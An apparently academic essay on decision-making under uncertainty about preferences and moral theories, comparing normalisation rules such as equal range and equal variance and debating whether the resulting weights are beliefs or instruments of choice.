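London and Mohseni consider reflection in which people notice distinctions they had not drawn before. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain from such reflection before it acts. Their proof assumes that the agent doesn't expect further thought to make an option look better or worse on average. The loudness model leaves out this kind of reflection because it lists every hypothesis in advance. It can represent an agent that learns which hypothesis is correct, but not an agent that thinks of a new one.

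### Why the weights make poor predictions

An agent with a credence of 0.4 in hypothesis 2 should expect a 40% chance of learning that hypothesis 2 is correct, even if its weight is 0.57. The gap is much larger for the foundation's leader. The view that cages matter has a weight of 27%, but the chance that a perfectly reliable inquiry would support it is 1%. A leader who used the weight to plan next year's budget would set aside far too much money for hens.

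Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a similar mistake about the wife who believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering but bets as though it were 90%. His employer will extend his contract only if the chance is above 80%. If the employer infers her belief from her bets, it will extend the contract, which it would not do if it knew what she believes.

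Unlike a rational agent's credence, a weight can differ from the average value the agent expects it to have after getting more evidence. A credence must equal that average, since otherwise the agent should already have changed its mind. But if the agent is about to learn which hypothesis is correct, the weight of hypothesis 2 will become 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.4, so the agent can expect a weight of 0.57 to fall on average.

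This is not irrational, because rescaling the weights after each piece of evidence changes their unit. The total *Z* is 1.4 now, but it will be 1 if the agent learns that hypothesis 1 is correct and 2 if it learns that hypothesis 2 is. Multiplying the weight on hypothesis 2 by the value of *Z* at the time undoes the rescaling. The product is 0.8 now, and it will be 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also 0.8.

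### Why the scales must stay fixed

The update rule assumes that evidence changes the agent's credences but not the scale that applies in each world. An agent may learn which scale is correct, as in the split version of hypothesis 2, but it must not choose new scales in response to evidence.

Suppose an agent gives hypothesis 2 a scale of 2 now, but will reset both scales to 1 after hearing any evidence. Someone offers it a free answer about which hypothesis is correct, and the answer is right 60% of the time under either hypothesis. If the answer is 1, the agent's credence in hypothesis 2 falls to 0.31, and with equal scales it will choose A. If the answer is 2, its credence rises to 0.5 and it will choose B. By the agent's present utilities, hearing the answer and then choosing this way is worth 0.84, while choosing B without hearing the answer is worth 0.88. The agent would therefore give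 up as much as 0.04 in utility to avoid free information.

An agent that keeps a scale of 2 has no such reason to avoid the answer. It will choose B after answer 1 and find B and C equally good after answer 2, so the information neither helps nor harms it. The agent that resets its scales violates Good's condition that an agent will later choose as it now plans to. Any rule that recalculates the scales from the options still available may have the same problem.

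*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* adopts a version of this requirement as an axiom: how strongly someone prefers one payment to another in a given state must not depend on what they have observed. In one version of Tsakas's example, the wife knows about the drug trial and thinks her husband has a 40% chance of recovering. If she learns that he got the drug, her belief rises to 70%, but a dollar is still worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The weight of recovery rises from 0.982 to 0.995, and the most she would pay for insurance worth $100,000 if he stays paralysed falls from about $1,800 to about $530. An observer who knew the first price, and that the news was 3.5 times as likely if he recovers, could predict the second price without knowing her beliefs or what money is worth to her.

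*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* warns that such predictions can go wrong in insurance when the customer's behaviour affects the risk. An insurer may then describe the customer's present preferences correctly but get the customer's probabilities and utilities wrong, and so misjudge what the customer will want after new information arrives. The loudness model avoids this problem by assuming that no strategy affects which hypothesis is correct.

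### Learning and combining people's preferences

Fallenstein and Stiennon distinguish learning which preferences are correct from combining the preferences of different people, and the update rule makes this distinction precise. A weight changes only when the hypotheses give the evidence different probabilities. If Ann and Bob agree about how the world works, they give any observation the same probability, so a planner acting for both has no reason to change how much each of them counts, but new facts may still change which option serves Ann best.

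The weights given to different people can shift, however, if those people disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy. A robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't follow it, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys cake.

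Suppose a robot's policy cannot be made better for one person without making it worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must then multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal, observing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would have stayed equal and the robot would have split the cake, as Harsanyi's theorem implies.

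This is the same formula as the update rule for hypotheses. Critch and Russell show that such a robot acts exactly like a single agent that is unsure whether Alice's beliefs and preferences or Bob's are correct. So a change in the weights does not by itself show that an agent is learning what it ought to want. In the cake example, the change settles a bet, and the colour is no evidence that Alice has a better claim to the cake. Bob still wants the cake just as much after losing, so he has a motive to back out, and Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if both sides remain willing to honour it. When an agent finds evidence against a hypothesis about its own correct preferences, there is no losing party who must be held to a bargain.

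## Rules for setting the weights

An agent can update its weights on evidence, but it needs weights to start from. If it has no opinion about the relative scales, it could use a rule that calculates them from the preference relations. Such a rule picks a measure of how widely a utility function spreads out the options, then rescales every hypothesis until the measure is the same for all of them. Write spread(*m*) for the measure applied to hypothesis *m*'s normalised utilities, which run from 0 to 1. The weights are then

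L(*m*) = [P(*m*) / spread(*m*)] / Σ [P(*n*) / spread(*n*)]

where the sum runs over all hypotheses *n*. The smaller a hypothesis's spread, the larger its weight is relative to its credence.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, compare several rules of this kind. For outcomes A, B and C, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, four of them give these results:

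| Measure made equal | Spread, hypothesis 1 | Spread, hypothesis 2 | Weight of hypothesis 2 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (best minus worst) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | A |
| Best minus mean | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.47 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.34 | A |

Andrew Sepielli and Amartya Sen suggested the last two rules, but only to show that equal range is arbitrary. Both rules give different weights to theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one theory puts nine options at 1 and one at 0, and another puts one at 1 and nine at 0. The best option is 0.1 above the mean on the first theory and 0.9 above it on the second, so Sepielli's rule counts the first theory nine times as heavily as the second, while Sen's rule does the opposite.

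### Equal range

Equalising the range of each theory's utilities over all outcomes makes each theory's weight equal to its credence. This rule is simple, and it stops a theory from dominating the others just because its utilities are written in large numbers.

A problem with this rule is that the range depends only on the two most extreme outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a woman with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family of four by lying. If the absolutist theory puts lying at the bottom of its scale and honesty at the top, lying loses the whole range. Saving the family gains only about four units out of twenty billion on the utilitarian scale, so under this rule she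 should tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

Some theories have no range. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no best possible option, because more happiness is always possible (Gustafsson 2022, *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*).

Ted Lockhart's version of the rule avoids infinite ranges by equalising the range over the options available in each decision. It is also easier to use, since the agent only has to consider those options. But if there are only two options, every theory that prefers one of them counts in proportion to its credence, however much is at stake. A Kantian may think a lie matters enormously and a utilitarian may think it hardly matters, but the rule treats the stakes as equal.

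It can also produce cycles. Suppose three hypotheses are equally likely and rank three options in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X, so an agent offered two options at a time would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The same happens with any rule that makes a measure of spread equal within each decision, because with two options every such measure depends only on the gap between them.

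### Equal variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. This is equivalent to equalising the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The rule reduces the influence of theories that put most options at the extremes. If a theory puts half of all options at 0 and half at 1, its standard deviation is 0.5. If another puts 1% at each end and the rest at 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.07, so the second theory gets about seven times as much weight for the same credence.

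They base their argument for the rule on a principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They make this principle precise in two ways.

The first is geometric, and treats a theory's utilities for *n* options as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. Theories on which all options are equally good lie on a straight line and have no influence on any decision. A theory's influence is then its distance from that line. The nearest point on the line has the theory's mean utility in every coordinate, so the distance is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. For hypotheses 1 and 2, the distances are about 0.71 and 0.75. Making these distances equal also makes the variances equal.

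This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences in each coordinate, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. If we take only the largest difference, it supports equalising the range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that the geometric argument doesn't settle the matter on its own.

The other argument uses the idea of voting power. If the credence in one theory rises very slightly, and we don't know how the rest of the credence is distributed, the chance that this switches the choice from one option to another is proportional to the difference in utility between them on that theory. The gain from switching, according to the same theory, is also that difference, so the expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. Adding up the squared differences for all pairs of options gives a multiple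 of the variance. If we count only the chance of switching the choice, we should equalise the average difference between options instead. Including the gain seems right, because when a choice is trivial according to a theory, little is lost by that theory's standards if it is overruled.

The weights set by equal variance depend on how many options of each kind there are. If we add an outcome that both hypotheses rank level with C, the weight of hypothesis 2 rises from 0.388 to 0.398. The agent still chooses A, because B is best only when that weight is above 3/7, or about 0.429. But if the credence in hypothesis 2 is 0.435, adding the duplicate raises the hypothesis's weight from 0.423 to 0.433, and the agent switches from A to B because of an outcome it doesn't choose.

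MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would weight the options using the probabilities the agent assigned, before any evidence, to facing each set of options. Dividing C into two more specific versions then changes nothing, because they split C's probability between them. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't help when a duplicate is an additional option with its own probability. He also doubts that what someone should do now can depend on the probabilities they started with.

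Equal say has a more basic problem. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone divided equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a religion that tells people to take it easy, modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Baker thinks this person should put far more time and money into helping others than into bowling, but equal variance gives the two views the same influence. The criticism applies fully if we calculate the variance within each decision, which Baker reports MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend in their book. If we calculate it over all the decisions an agent might face, Singer's view can count for more when lives are at stake than when they aren't, but it still can't count for more than Dudeism overall.

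Fairness doesn't justify that limit, because giving a theory little influence wrongs nobody. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They think equal say is more useful when there is no true comparison, or when the true comparison would let an improbable theory determine almost every choice.

### Anchoring on agreement

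Ross and Tarsney propose taking the unit from something the theories agree about, which fits the same formula. If the hypotheses agree about the difference in value between two options, spread(*m*) is the normalised gap between those options. This method uses the theories' content as well as the shape of their utility functions, and it allows one theory to have higher stakes than another.

But different anchors can give very different weights. Hypotheses 1 and 2 rank A, B and C in opposite orders, so they agree about no pair of sure outcomes. They do both prefer B to certain lotteries between A and C, and we could use B's advantage over such a lottery as the unit:

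| Chance of A in the lottery (otherwise C) | B's advantage, hypothesis 1 | B's advantage, hypothesis 2 | Weight of hypothesis 2 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 | C |

The hypotheses must therefore agree both about which option is better and about how much better it is, which is the comparison we were trying to make.

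Even a natural anchor can let one theory determine almost every choice. Average and total utilitarianism give the same value to a world with one person in it, so we might equate them there. If we could quadruple a population of eight billion by halving average well-being, total well-being would rise by eight billion times the present average, while average well-being would fall by half the present average. We should then go ahead unless our credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in sixteen billion. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that if we instead equate the theories at worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every choice.

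### Conditions on a rule

Instead of judging rules by examples, we could ask which general conditions they should satisfy. Boutilier looked to the foundational axioms of decision theory for such conditions, and considered what they mean for programs that try to learn a user's preferences. The four axioms for lotteries leave the scales open, so we need conditions on the rule itself. For a finite list of options, these are plausible:

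- Individual normalisation: the rule chooses a representative for each hypothesis separately, then averages the representatives by credence.
- Continuity: the overall ranking doesn't jump when the credences change slightly.
- Symmetry: relabelling the options makes no difference.
- Reflection: reversing a hypothesis's preferences turns its representative upside down and changes nothing else.
- Indifference to clones: if every credible hypothesis ranks two options as exactly equal, removing one of them makes no difference.

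Equal range satisfies all five conditions. Equal variance fails the last, as the duplicate of C showed, and the rules that Sen and Sepielli mentioned also fail reflection. But a rule that equalises the largest gap between neighbouring options satisfies all five too, so the conditions don't single out equal range. That rule gives hypothesis 2 a weight of 1/3.

We might also want independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing an option never changes how the others rank. Equal range fails this. Suppose the credence in hypothesis 2 is 0.45. Of A, B and C, B is then the best, with a value of 0.58 against 0.55 for A. Now add D, with a utility of 0.5 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2. The range under hypothesis 2 doubles, so the differences between A, B and C under that hypothesis count for half as much. A is now worth 0.775 and B 0.625, so the agent switches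 from B to A, even though it would never choose D.

No rule can satisfy this condition together with symmetry and individual normalisation. Suppose hypotheses 1 and 2 each have a credence of 0.5 and only A and B are available. Hypothesis 1 prefers A and hypothesis 2 prefers B, so swapping the labels A and B swaps the hypotheses, and by symmetry the agent must be indifferent. The same is true of B and C, and of A and C. By independence, the agent must still be indifferent between each pair when all three options are available. But a weighted sum makes A and B equal only if the weight of hypothesis 2 is 3/7, B and C only if it is 2/3, and A and C only if it is 1/2.

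One could give up symmetry, since real options have structure that arbitrary relabelling ignores. A rule is also flawed if it lets people reduce a theory's influence by adding impossible outcomes that the theory ranks very high or very low. But an agent that doesn't yet know which outcomes are possible needs weights that it won't revise when it finds out.

A weaker condition keeps symmetry and requires only that irrelevant observations make no difference. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two choices. Only the first choice matters under hypothesis 1, and only the second under hypothesis 2, and the gap between the options is the same size in each. With equal credences, equal range and equal variance both give each hypothesis a weight of 0.5. Now let the agent see a coin toss before the first choice. The coin doesn't matter under either hypothesis, but the agent has more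 plans available because it can choose differently after heads and after tails. The range over complete plans stays the same, but the variance under hypothesis 1 halves, so equal variance raises that hypothesis's weight to 0.59. Averaging the variance over separate decisions, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose, avoids this problem.

### Choices that are worse on every hypothesis

Gustafsson argues that approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons can lead to plans that are worse according to every theory the agent finds credible. Suppose an agent thinks two hypotheses equally likely, and is about to read a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. The options it then faces depend on which hypothesis the argument supports:

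| Argument supports | Option | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Hypothesis 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Hypothesis 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

An agent that follows its most probable theory goes up in both cases. So does an agent that equalises the range or variance within each decision, because with two options and two hypotheses, either rule favours the more credible hypothesis.

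If hypothesis 1 is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. The figures under hypothesis 2 are the same, so the agent follows a plan that is worse whichever hypothesis is correct. Someone who rejects intertheoretic comparisons can't dismiss these calculations on that ground, because they compare values only within each hypothesis.

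Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate random event determines the options. This avoids making them depend on the argument, which may seem artificial. The agent's plan is then worth 5.3 under each hypothesis, and always going down is worth 6.

Fixing the relative scale once avoids the problem. Let *k* be the scale of hypothesis 2 relative to hypothesis 1, which stays the same whatever the agent reads. If the argument supports hypothesis 1, going up gains 1 with a credence of 0.6 and loses 3*k* with a credence of 0.4, so the agent goes up only if *k* is below 0.5. If the argument supports hypothesis 2, it goes up only if *k* is above 2, so no value of *k* makes it go up in both cases. More generally, an agent with fixed positive scales follows a plan that maximises one weighted sum of the hypotheses' expected values. No other plan can be better under every hypothesis, because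 it would then have a higher sum. The weights can still change with the evidence as long as the scales stay fixed.

Gustafsson accepts this, and thinks that maximising expected value may be the best approach even if the scales are arbitrary. He is less happy with fixing the scales by normalising over all the plans available at the start, because what the agent should do would then depend on options it can no longer reach. This is a good reason to doubt that the plans available at the start should determine the scales. But an agent that picked the same scales at random would make the same choices, so the objection doesn't show that keeping those scales leads to bad decisions.

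### Whether a rule hides a preference

Every normalisation rule commits the agent to particular trade-offs. Suppose someone would enjoy a hamburger more than a salad but thinks that eating meat may be wrong. If these are the only options, equal range and equal variance both imply that they should eat the hamburger until their credence that it is wrong reaches 50%. Someone who would stop at 10% must think nine times as much is at stake if eating meat is wrong as if it is not. That is a reasonable preference, and a rule that excludes it seems to replace moral thinking with a formula. On this view, an agent should choose the scales directly, by considering the trade-offs they imply. If the agent has no preference about a trade-off, any scale is acceptable.

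However, people often have only a vague idea of the credence at which they would stop eating meat, and they still have to decide whether to eat it. A rule with attractive general properties gives them a default. It seems best to follow such a rule except where it conflicts with a firm judgment about a particular case. Many people's judgments will rule out some scales but leave more than one possible. For example, someone may be sure that they would stop eating meat before their credence reached 50%, and that they wouldn't stop at 0.1%, but have no view about most of the credences in between.

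### Leaving the weights imprecise

An agent in this position could accept a range of weights. When the relative scale of theories is indeterminate, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents them with a set of value functions, each combining the theories at a different permitted scale. The agent can't assign probabilities to these scales and average them, because there is no correct scale to be uncertain about.

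Suppose again that the weight of hypothesis 2 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi permits any option that is best at some weight in the range. It permits A and B, but not C, which is best only at weights of at least 2/3. Raising the upper limit slightly past 2/3 would make C permissible too, so the limits need some justification.

The cautious maxmin rule selects the option whose lowest value within the range is highest. The lowest values are 0.4 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.4 for C, so it selects B. But adding a constant to every utility under one hypothesis can change the choice. If we subtract 1 from every utility under hypothesis 1, the lowest values become 0 for A, −0.04 for B and −0.2 for C, and the rule selects A. Levi's rule doesn't have this problem, because it only compares options at the same weight.

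Levi's rule can still permit a bad series of choices. In Gustafsson's example, suppose the relative scale *k* can be anything from 0.4 to 2.5. Going up is best in the first case if *k* is 0.4, and in the second if *k* is 2.5, so the rule permits going up in both, which is the plan that is worse under both hypotheses. A stricter rule, which Brian Weatherson proposed for imprecise credences, permits a series of choices only if a single function in the set makes all of them best. An agent that follows this rule can leave the scale open, but has to make all its choices as if it had settled on one value.

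An agent with imprecise weights can still settle many questions. With two hypotheses, the difference in value between two options changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so an option that is better at both ends of the range is better throughout. The agent can also decide whether to look for more evidence. The earlier plan of asking someone who is right nine times in ten, then taking A or C, is worth 0.9 at every weight. Without asking, the best option is worth at most 0.64 when the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent should therefore ask if doing so lowers the plan's value by less than 0.26, even though it can't yet say whether A is better than B.

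## Whether the weights are beliefs or instruments of decision

An agent can choose by its weights, update them and leave them imprecise without knowing whether they measure anything. A weight of 4/7 on hypothesis 2 might combine a belief with a fact about how much is at stake if the belief is true. Or it might only be the rate at which the agent will trade one hypothesis off against the other. Most of the disagreement is about the scale, but some philosophers think the credences need explaining too.

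### The weights as instruments

Fallenstein and Stiennon take the second view, on which the weights describe how the agent will decide rather than what it thinks is true. One argument is that a separate scale adds nothing the agent could act on. Another is that a weight is the product of a credence and a scale, so it is at least as arbitrary as either. Even if the evidence fixed the credence in hypothesis 2 at 0.4, the hypothesis's weight would still depend on the scale we chose, and no further evidence about it would determine that scale.

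Scepticism about comparing moral theories supports this view. Riedener quotes Edward Gracely, who in 1996 considered total utilitarianism and a person-affecting version that gives no weight to lives not created. Gracely couldn't see how to decide whether a small loss on the person-affecting theory is more or less important than a large loss on the total theory, because there is "no abstract scale of 'wrongness'" beyond the ranking within each theory. James Hudson made a related point in 1989 about someone unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only good. That person is certain that one of the two is worthless, so they can't believe there is a true rate of exchange between them. Hudson concluded that no reasonable procedure could take such uncertainty into account. Fallenstein and Stiennon's position is milder, since it lets the agent average as long as nobody mistakes the exchange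 rate for a fact they have discovered.

The main objection is that people seem to compare moral views all the time. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. A sceptic can reply that stealing has only moved up Laura's ranking of wrongs, perhaps past lying. But a change of rank wouldn't explain why averaging across moral views often seems sensible. Someone who thinks it slightly better to order factory-farmed chicken, but is fairly unsure whether animals have rights, seems to have a reason not to order it. That reason depends on how much worse ordering it would be if animals have rights, which can't be read off a ranking of wrongs.

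MacAskill and colleagues also think that a pair of theories very like Gracely's has an obvious common unit. Both theories assign value to the welfare of people who already exist, so a unit of that welfare should count the same on each. This is plausible, but about 7 billion people are alive and the expected number of future people is in the tens of trillions. With this unit, even a small credence in the total theory therefore determines almost every choice that affects the long-term future. Someone who rejects that result has a reason to doubt the unit.

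### A shared scale of choice-worthiness

MacAskill and colleagues hold that a weight combines a real credence with a real magnitude. They have to answer what they call the arbitrary unit argument, which they credit to Ittay Nissan-Rozen. According to this argument, a claim that one difference in value is as large as another is just a claim about how a theory ranks lotteries. The ranking fixes no unit, so comparing the sizes of units across theories is meaningless.

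They reject the first step and borrow their alternative from a debate about physical quantities. Comparativists hold that the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Absolutists hold that each object has its own amount of mass and that the relations follow from the amounts. Absolutists accept that everything could have been twice as massive, but comparativists deny this because all the relations would be the same. In Brent Mundy's version of absolutism, amounts of mass are abstract properties that exist whether or not any object has them. The same amounts therefore exist in every possible world, and we can use them to compare an object's mass in one world with its mass in another.

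On the corresponding view of ethics, every option has an amount of choice-worthiness, and the same amounts exist whichever theory is true. The gap between A and C under hypothesis 2 can therefore really be twice the gap under hypothesis 1. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this view also makes sense of ordinary remarks, such as that something is better than it used to be or better than one thought. They add that anyone who already believes in moral facts should have little trouble accepting moral properties.

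They don't claim that the amounts are easy to discover. Finding the right scale is part of ordinary moral reasoning, which relies on intuitions about cases and on theoretical arguments. The woman who comes to value everyone's welfare equally could do so either by lowering the value she gives her friends' welfare or by raising the value she gives strangers'. She should mostly believe the first version if the new theory's simplicity persuaded her, and the second if she was persuaded by how arbitrary it is that she knows some people and not others.

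One of Christian Tarsney's two objections to MacAskill and colleagues is that even if options have absolute amounts of value, an agent's theories may not be about those amounts, since a person can believe in utilitarianism and be a comparativist about value. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their account applies only if absolutism is true, and that theories tied to comparativism may have no common unit. This concedes a good deal, because a thoughtful agent will also be unsure about absolutism, and will then have some hypotheses with a common unit and some without.

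The other objection concerns two people who have the same credences and make the same comparisons, but every theory one of them believes is an amplified version of a theory the other believes. It is hard to see what in their minds could make this true. MacAskill and colleagues accept the possibility, and suggest that the amounts of value found in the actual world settle which versions a person's thoughts are about. Riedener has a similar doubt about views on which the amount of value determines how strongly one ought to feel. If two people care about the same things in the same proportions, but one is devastated whenever the other is a little disappointed, he thinks the first is more emotional and neither is wrong about value.

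The absolute amounts don't affect any decision, because a multiplier common to all the theories cancels when we rescale the weights. A defender could therefore give up the absolute amounts and keep only the ratios between theories, but the absolute amounts were supposed to explain those ratios.

Jennifer Carr proposed a way to keep credences about value while doing without theories. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarises it, the agent has credences directly in how choice-worthy each option is. The value of an option *a* is then

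Σ *cr*(the choice-worthiness of *a* is λ) × λ

where *cr* is the agent's credence and the sum runs over the possible amounts λ. Suppose Alice, with her £20, is sure that the restaurant meal is worth 2. She thinks it 70% likely that the bed nets are worth 1 and 30% likely that they are worth 50. The nets are then worth 0.7 + 15 = 15.7, so she should buy them, and she never has to name a theory.

This fits how many people think, because they doubt particular duties more often than whole theories. But the sum makes sense only if 1 and 50 are in the same unit, which the meal provides here. If Alice also doubted whether the meal is worth the same in both cases, she would know only ratios, and her choice could depend on which option she used as the unit. Carr's approach removes the need to compare theories, but credences about amounts already include that comparison.

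### Comparisons defined by the ranking

Riedener asks what such numbers mean. If someone says that saving Edward's life is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte's, we don't know what would be different if the figure were 5.8. He answers that the overall ranking under uncertainty gives the numbers their meaning. On this view, saying that a gap is twice as large under hypothesis 2 means that the correct ranking trades the hypotheses off at that rate when their probabilities are equal.

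Riedener treats credences in the same way. He defines a person's credence in a theory as the importance it has in their judgments about which option is better, once its scale has been separated out using the hypothetical comparisons described earlier. A definition based on introspection could give a different result. Someone asked to spread numbers over the theories to match how confident they feel might give one theory 0 but still let it count heavily in those judgments. Riedener would say that they do have some credence in the theory and have misread their own confidence.

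MacAskill and colleagues object to this definition, as they do to Ross's proposal, that we judge what to do by comparing the theories, so the judgment can't be what makes the comparison true. Riedener replies that the definition gives only what a comparison means, not what makes it true. To explain what makes it true, he offers constructivism, the view that a comparison is true because reasonable deliberation would arrive at it. Deliberation is reasonable if it follows norms that apply to beliefs in general. The norms he suggests are that we should prefer simpler sets of credences, change our beliefs no more than new evidence requires, and prefer beliefs that support one another.

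Suppose someone has always believed that only pleasure has value and now finds evidence that beauty has value too. They should give pleasure the same value whether or not beauty also has value. Treating pleasure as worth 113.27 times as much if beauty has value would be complicated, and it would imply that they may have been badly wrong about pleasure all along, which nothing in the new evidence suggests.

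The norms can conflict when theories have less in common. Suppose a person who had thought that only pleasure mattered considers a theory on which only acting on duties has value, and lying is much worse than failing to be kind. The simplest comparison gives acts of kindness the same value on both theories. But then lying might be enormously bad, and the person would have been enormously wrong. Giving kindness a lower value on the duty theory makes the possible error smaller. The person's own explanation of the error also matters. If they think they came to idolise kindness because they received little of it as a child, they probably overrated kindness and were right about the badness of harm.

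So two people who are unsure between the same two rankings can have different correct comparisons because they started from different beliefs. Riedener accepts this, and also that the norms will often yield only a rough comparison. He doubts, for example, that breaking a promise on one theory is exactly as bad as some definite number of hangnails on another. When theories overlap, constructivism gives the same answers as a shared scale without needing amounts of value. Its answers for other theories depend on how we balance the norms, and Riedener gives no rule for balancing them.

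He argues that some comparisons must hold. Suppose a theory that values only pleasure has a probability of 99% and a theory that values only beauty has 1%. In one outcome, a million people live long, happy lives and a small sketch by Paul Klee is destroyed. In the other, the sketch survives and the million people live in agony. Given the uncertainty, the first outcome seems clearly better, although it is worse according to the beauty theory. But Fallenstein and Stiennon could agree with this choice and still hold that it reflects only a willingness to trade.

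### Trade-offs as the agent's own preferences

On a fourth view, the rate of exchange between hypotheses is itself part of the agent's preferences. Vladimir Nesov suggests this when he remarks that a prior is as much a part of an agent's preferences as its utilities. Riedener calls the view subjectivism when the hypotheses are moral theories, and attributes roughly this position to Amelia Hicks. Hicks holds that the person deciding, rather than the moral theories, assigns the utilities that determine expected utility.

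This matches the usual understanding of decision theory, on which people may prefer apples to oranges or the reverse, as long as their preferences are consistent. It also requires no hidden quantity. Someone who would give up meat at a 10% credence that eating it is wrong, but not at 5%, may simply care that much about avoiding wrongdoing, without having measured anything.

Riedener objects that the view leaves no room for criticism. On a theory loosely based on Nietzsche, for example, it is best for an exceptional person to do as he pleases. The view implies that someone with a small credence in this theory could give it an enormous scale and do as he pleases without making a mistake. Riedener adds that a belief needs a standard of correctness, so these trade-offs wouldn't be beliefs. Riedener also objects that the view gives no guidance to someone who has no preference about the trade-off.

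A defender can accept that the trade-offs aren't beliefs, because that is the position being defended. We can also criticise the person who claims to be exceptional, as we criticise cruel people, whose preferences may be consistent. But such criticism relies on our own moral views, which is awkward when the agent's problem is that it doesn't know which moral views are right. The position is easier to defend when the question is about a person's own tastes, where few people would expect an outside standard.

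### Whether choices can show what someone believes

These disputes are part of a wider one about representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it had particular probabilities and utilities. In a recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott distinguishes two interpretations. For constructivists, preferences come first, and the probabilities are just a way to describe the pattern in them. For realists, credences exist in the mind independently of preferences and help to cause them. (Constructivism here is a view about credences, whereas Riedener's is about what makes comparisons true.)

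Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that a representation theorem can't settle on its own whether the weights are beliefs or instruments of decision. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, but still keeps her safe. Savage's method would still assign him his old beliefs, because it infers beliefs from preferences.

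To exclude such cases, we need an assumption that ties beliefs to preferences. Meacham and Weisberg think that any such assumption is either unsupported or uninteresting. As a claim about real people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If we instead define beliefs and utilities as whatever the theorem produces, everyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so advising anyone to do so is pointless.

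Riedener replies that his definition is meant for advice, not psychology. It sets out conditions that people's judgments should meet, so it is no objection that they often fail to. Someone who meets the conditions for only some theories still has definite credences relative to those theories. Riedener also doubts that there is always one right description of what a person believes. A person's considered judgments may favour a theory on which all welfare matters, while their emotions and habits favour one on which only human welfare does. This seems a fair defence of the definition as a tool, but it doesn't show that the numbers explain why people act as they do, as a realist wants credences to.

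Realists also have a problem, because very different numbers can produce the same preferences. In the choice between A, B and C, the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. We could write them as 6 and 4, which multiplies every average by ten and keeps the options in the same order. We could also replace each credence *p* with 10 to the power *p*, which gives 3.98 and 2.51, and change how we evaluate options. We would raise each of these numbers to the power of the option's utility under that hypothesis, then multiply the results. A gets 3.98, B gets 3.63 and C gets 2.51, the same order as the original averages of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.40.

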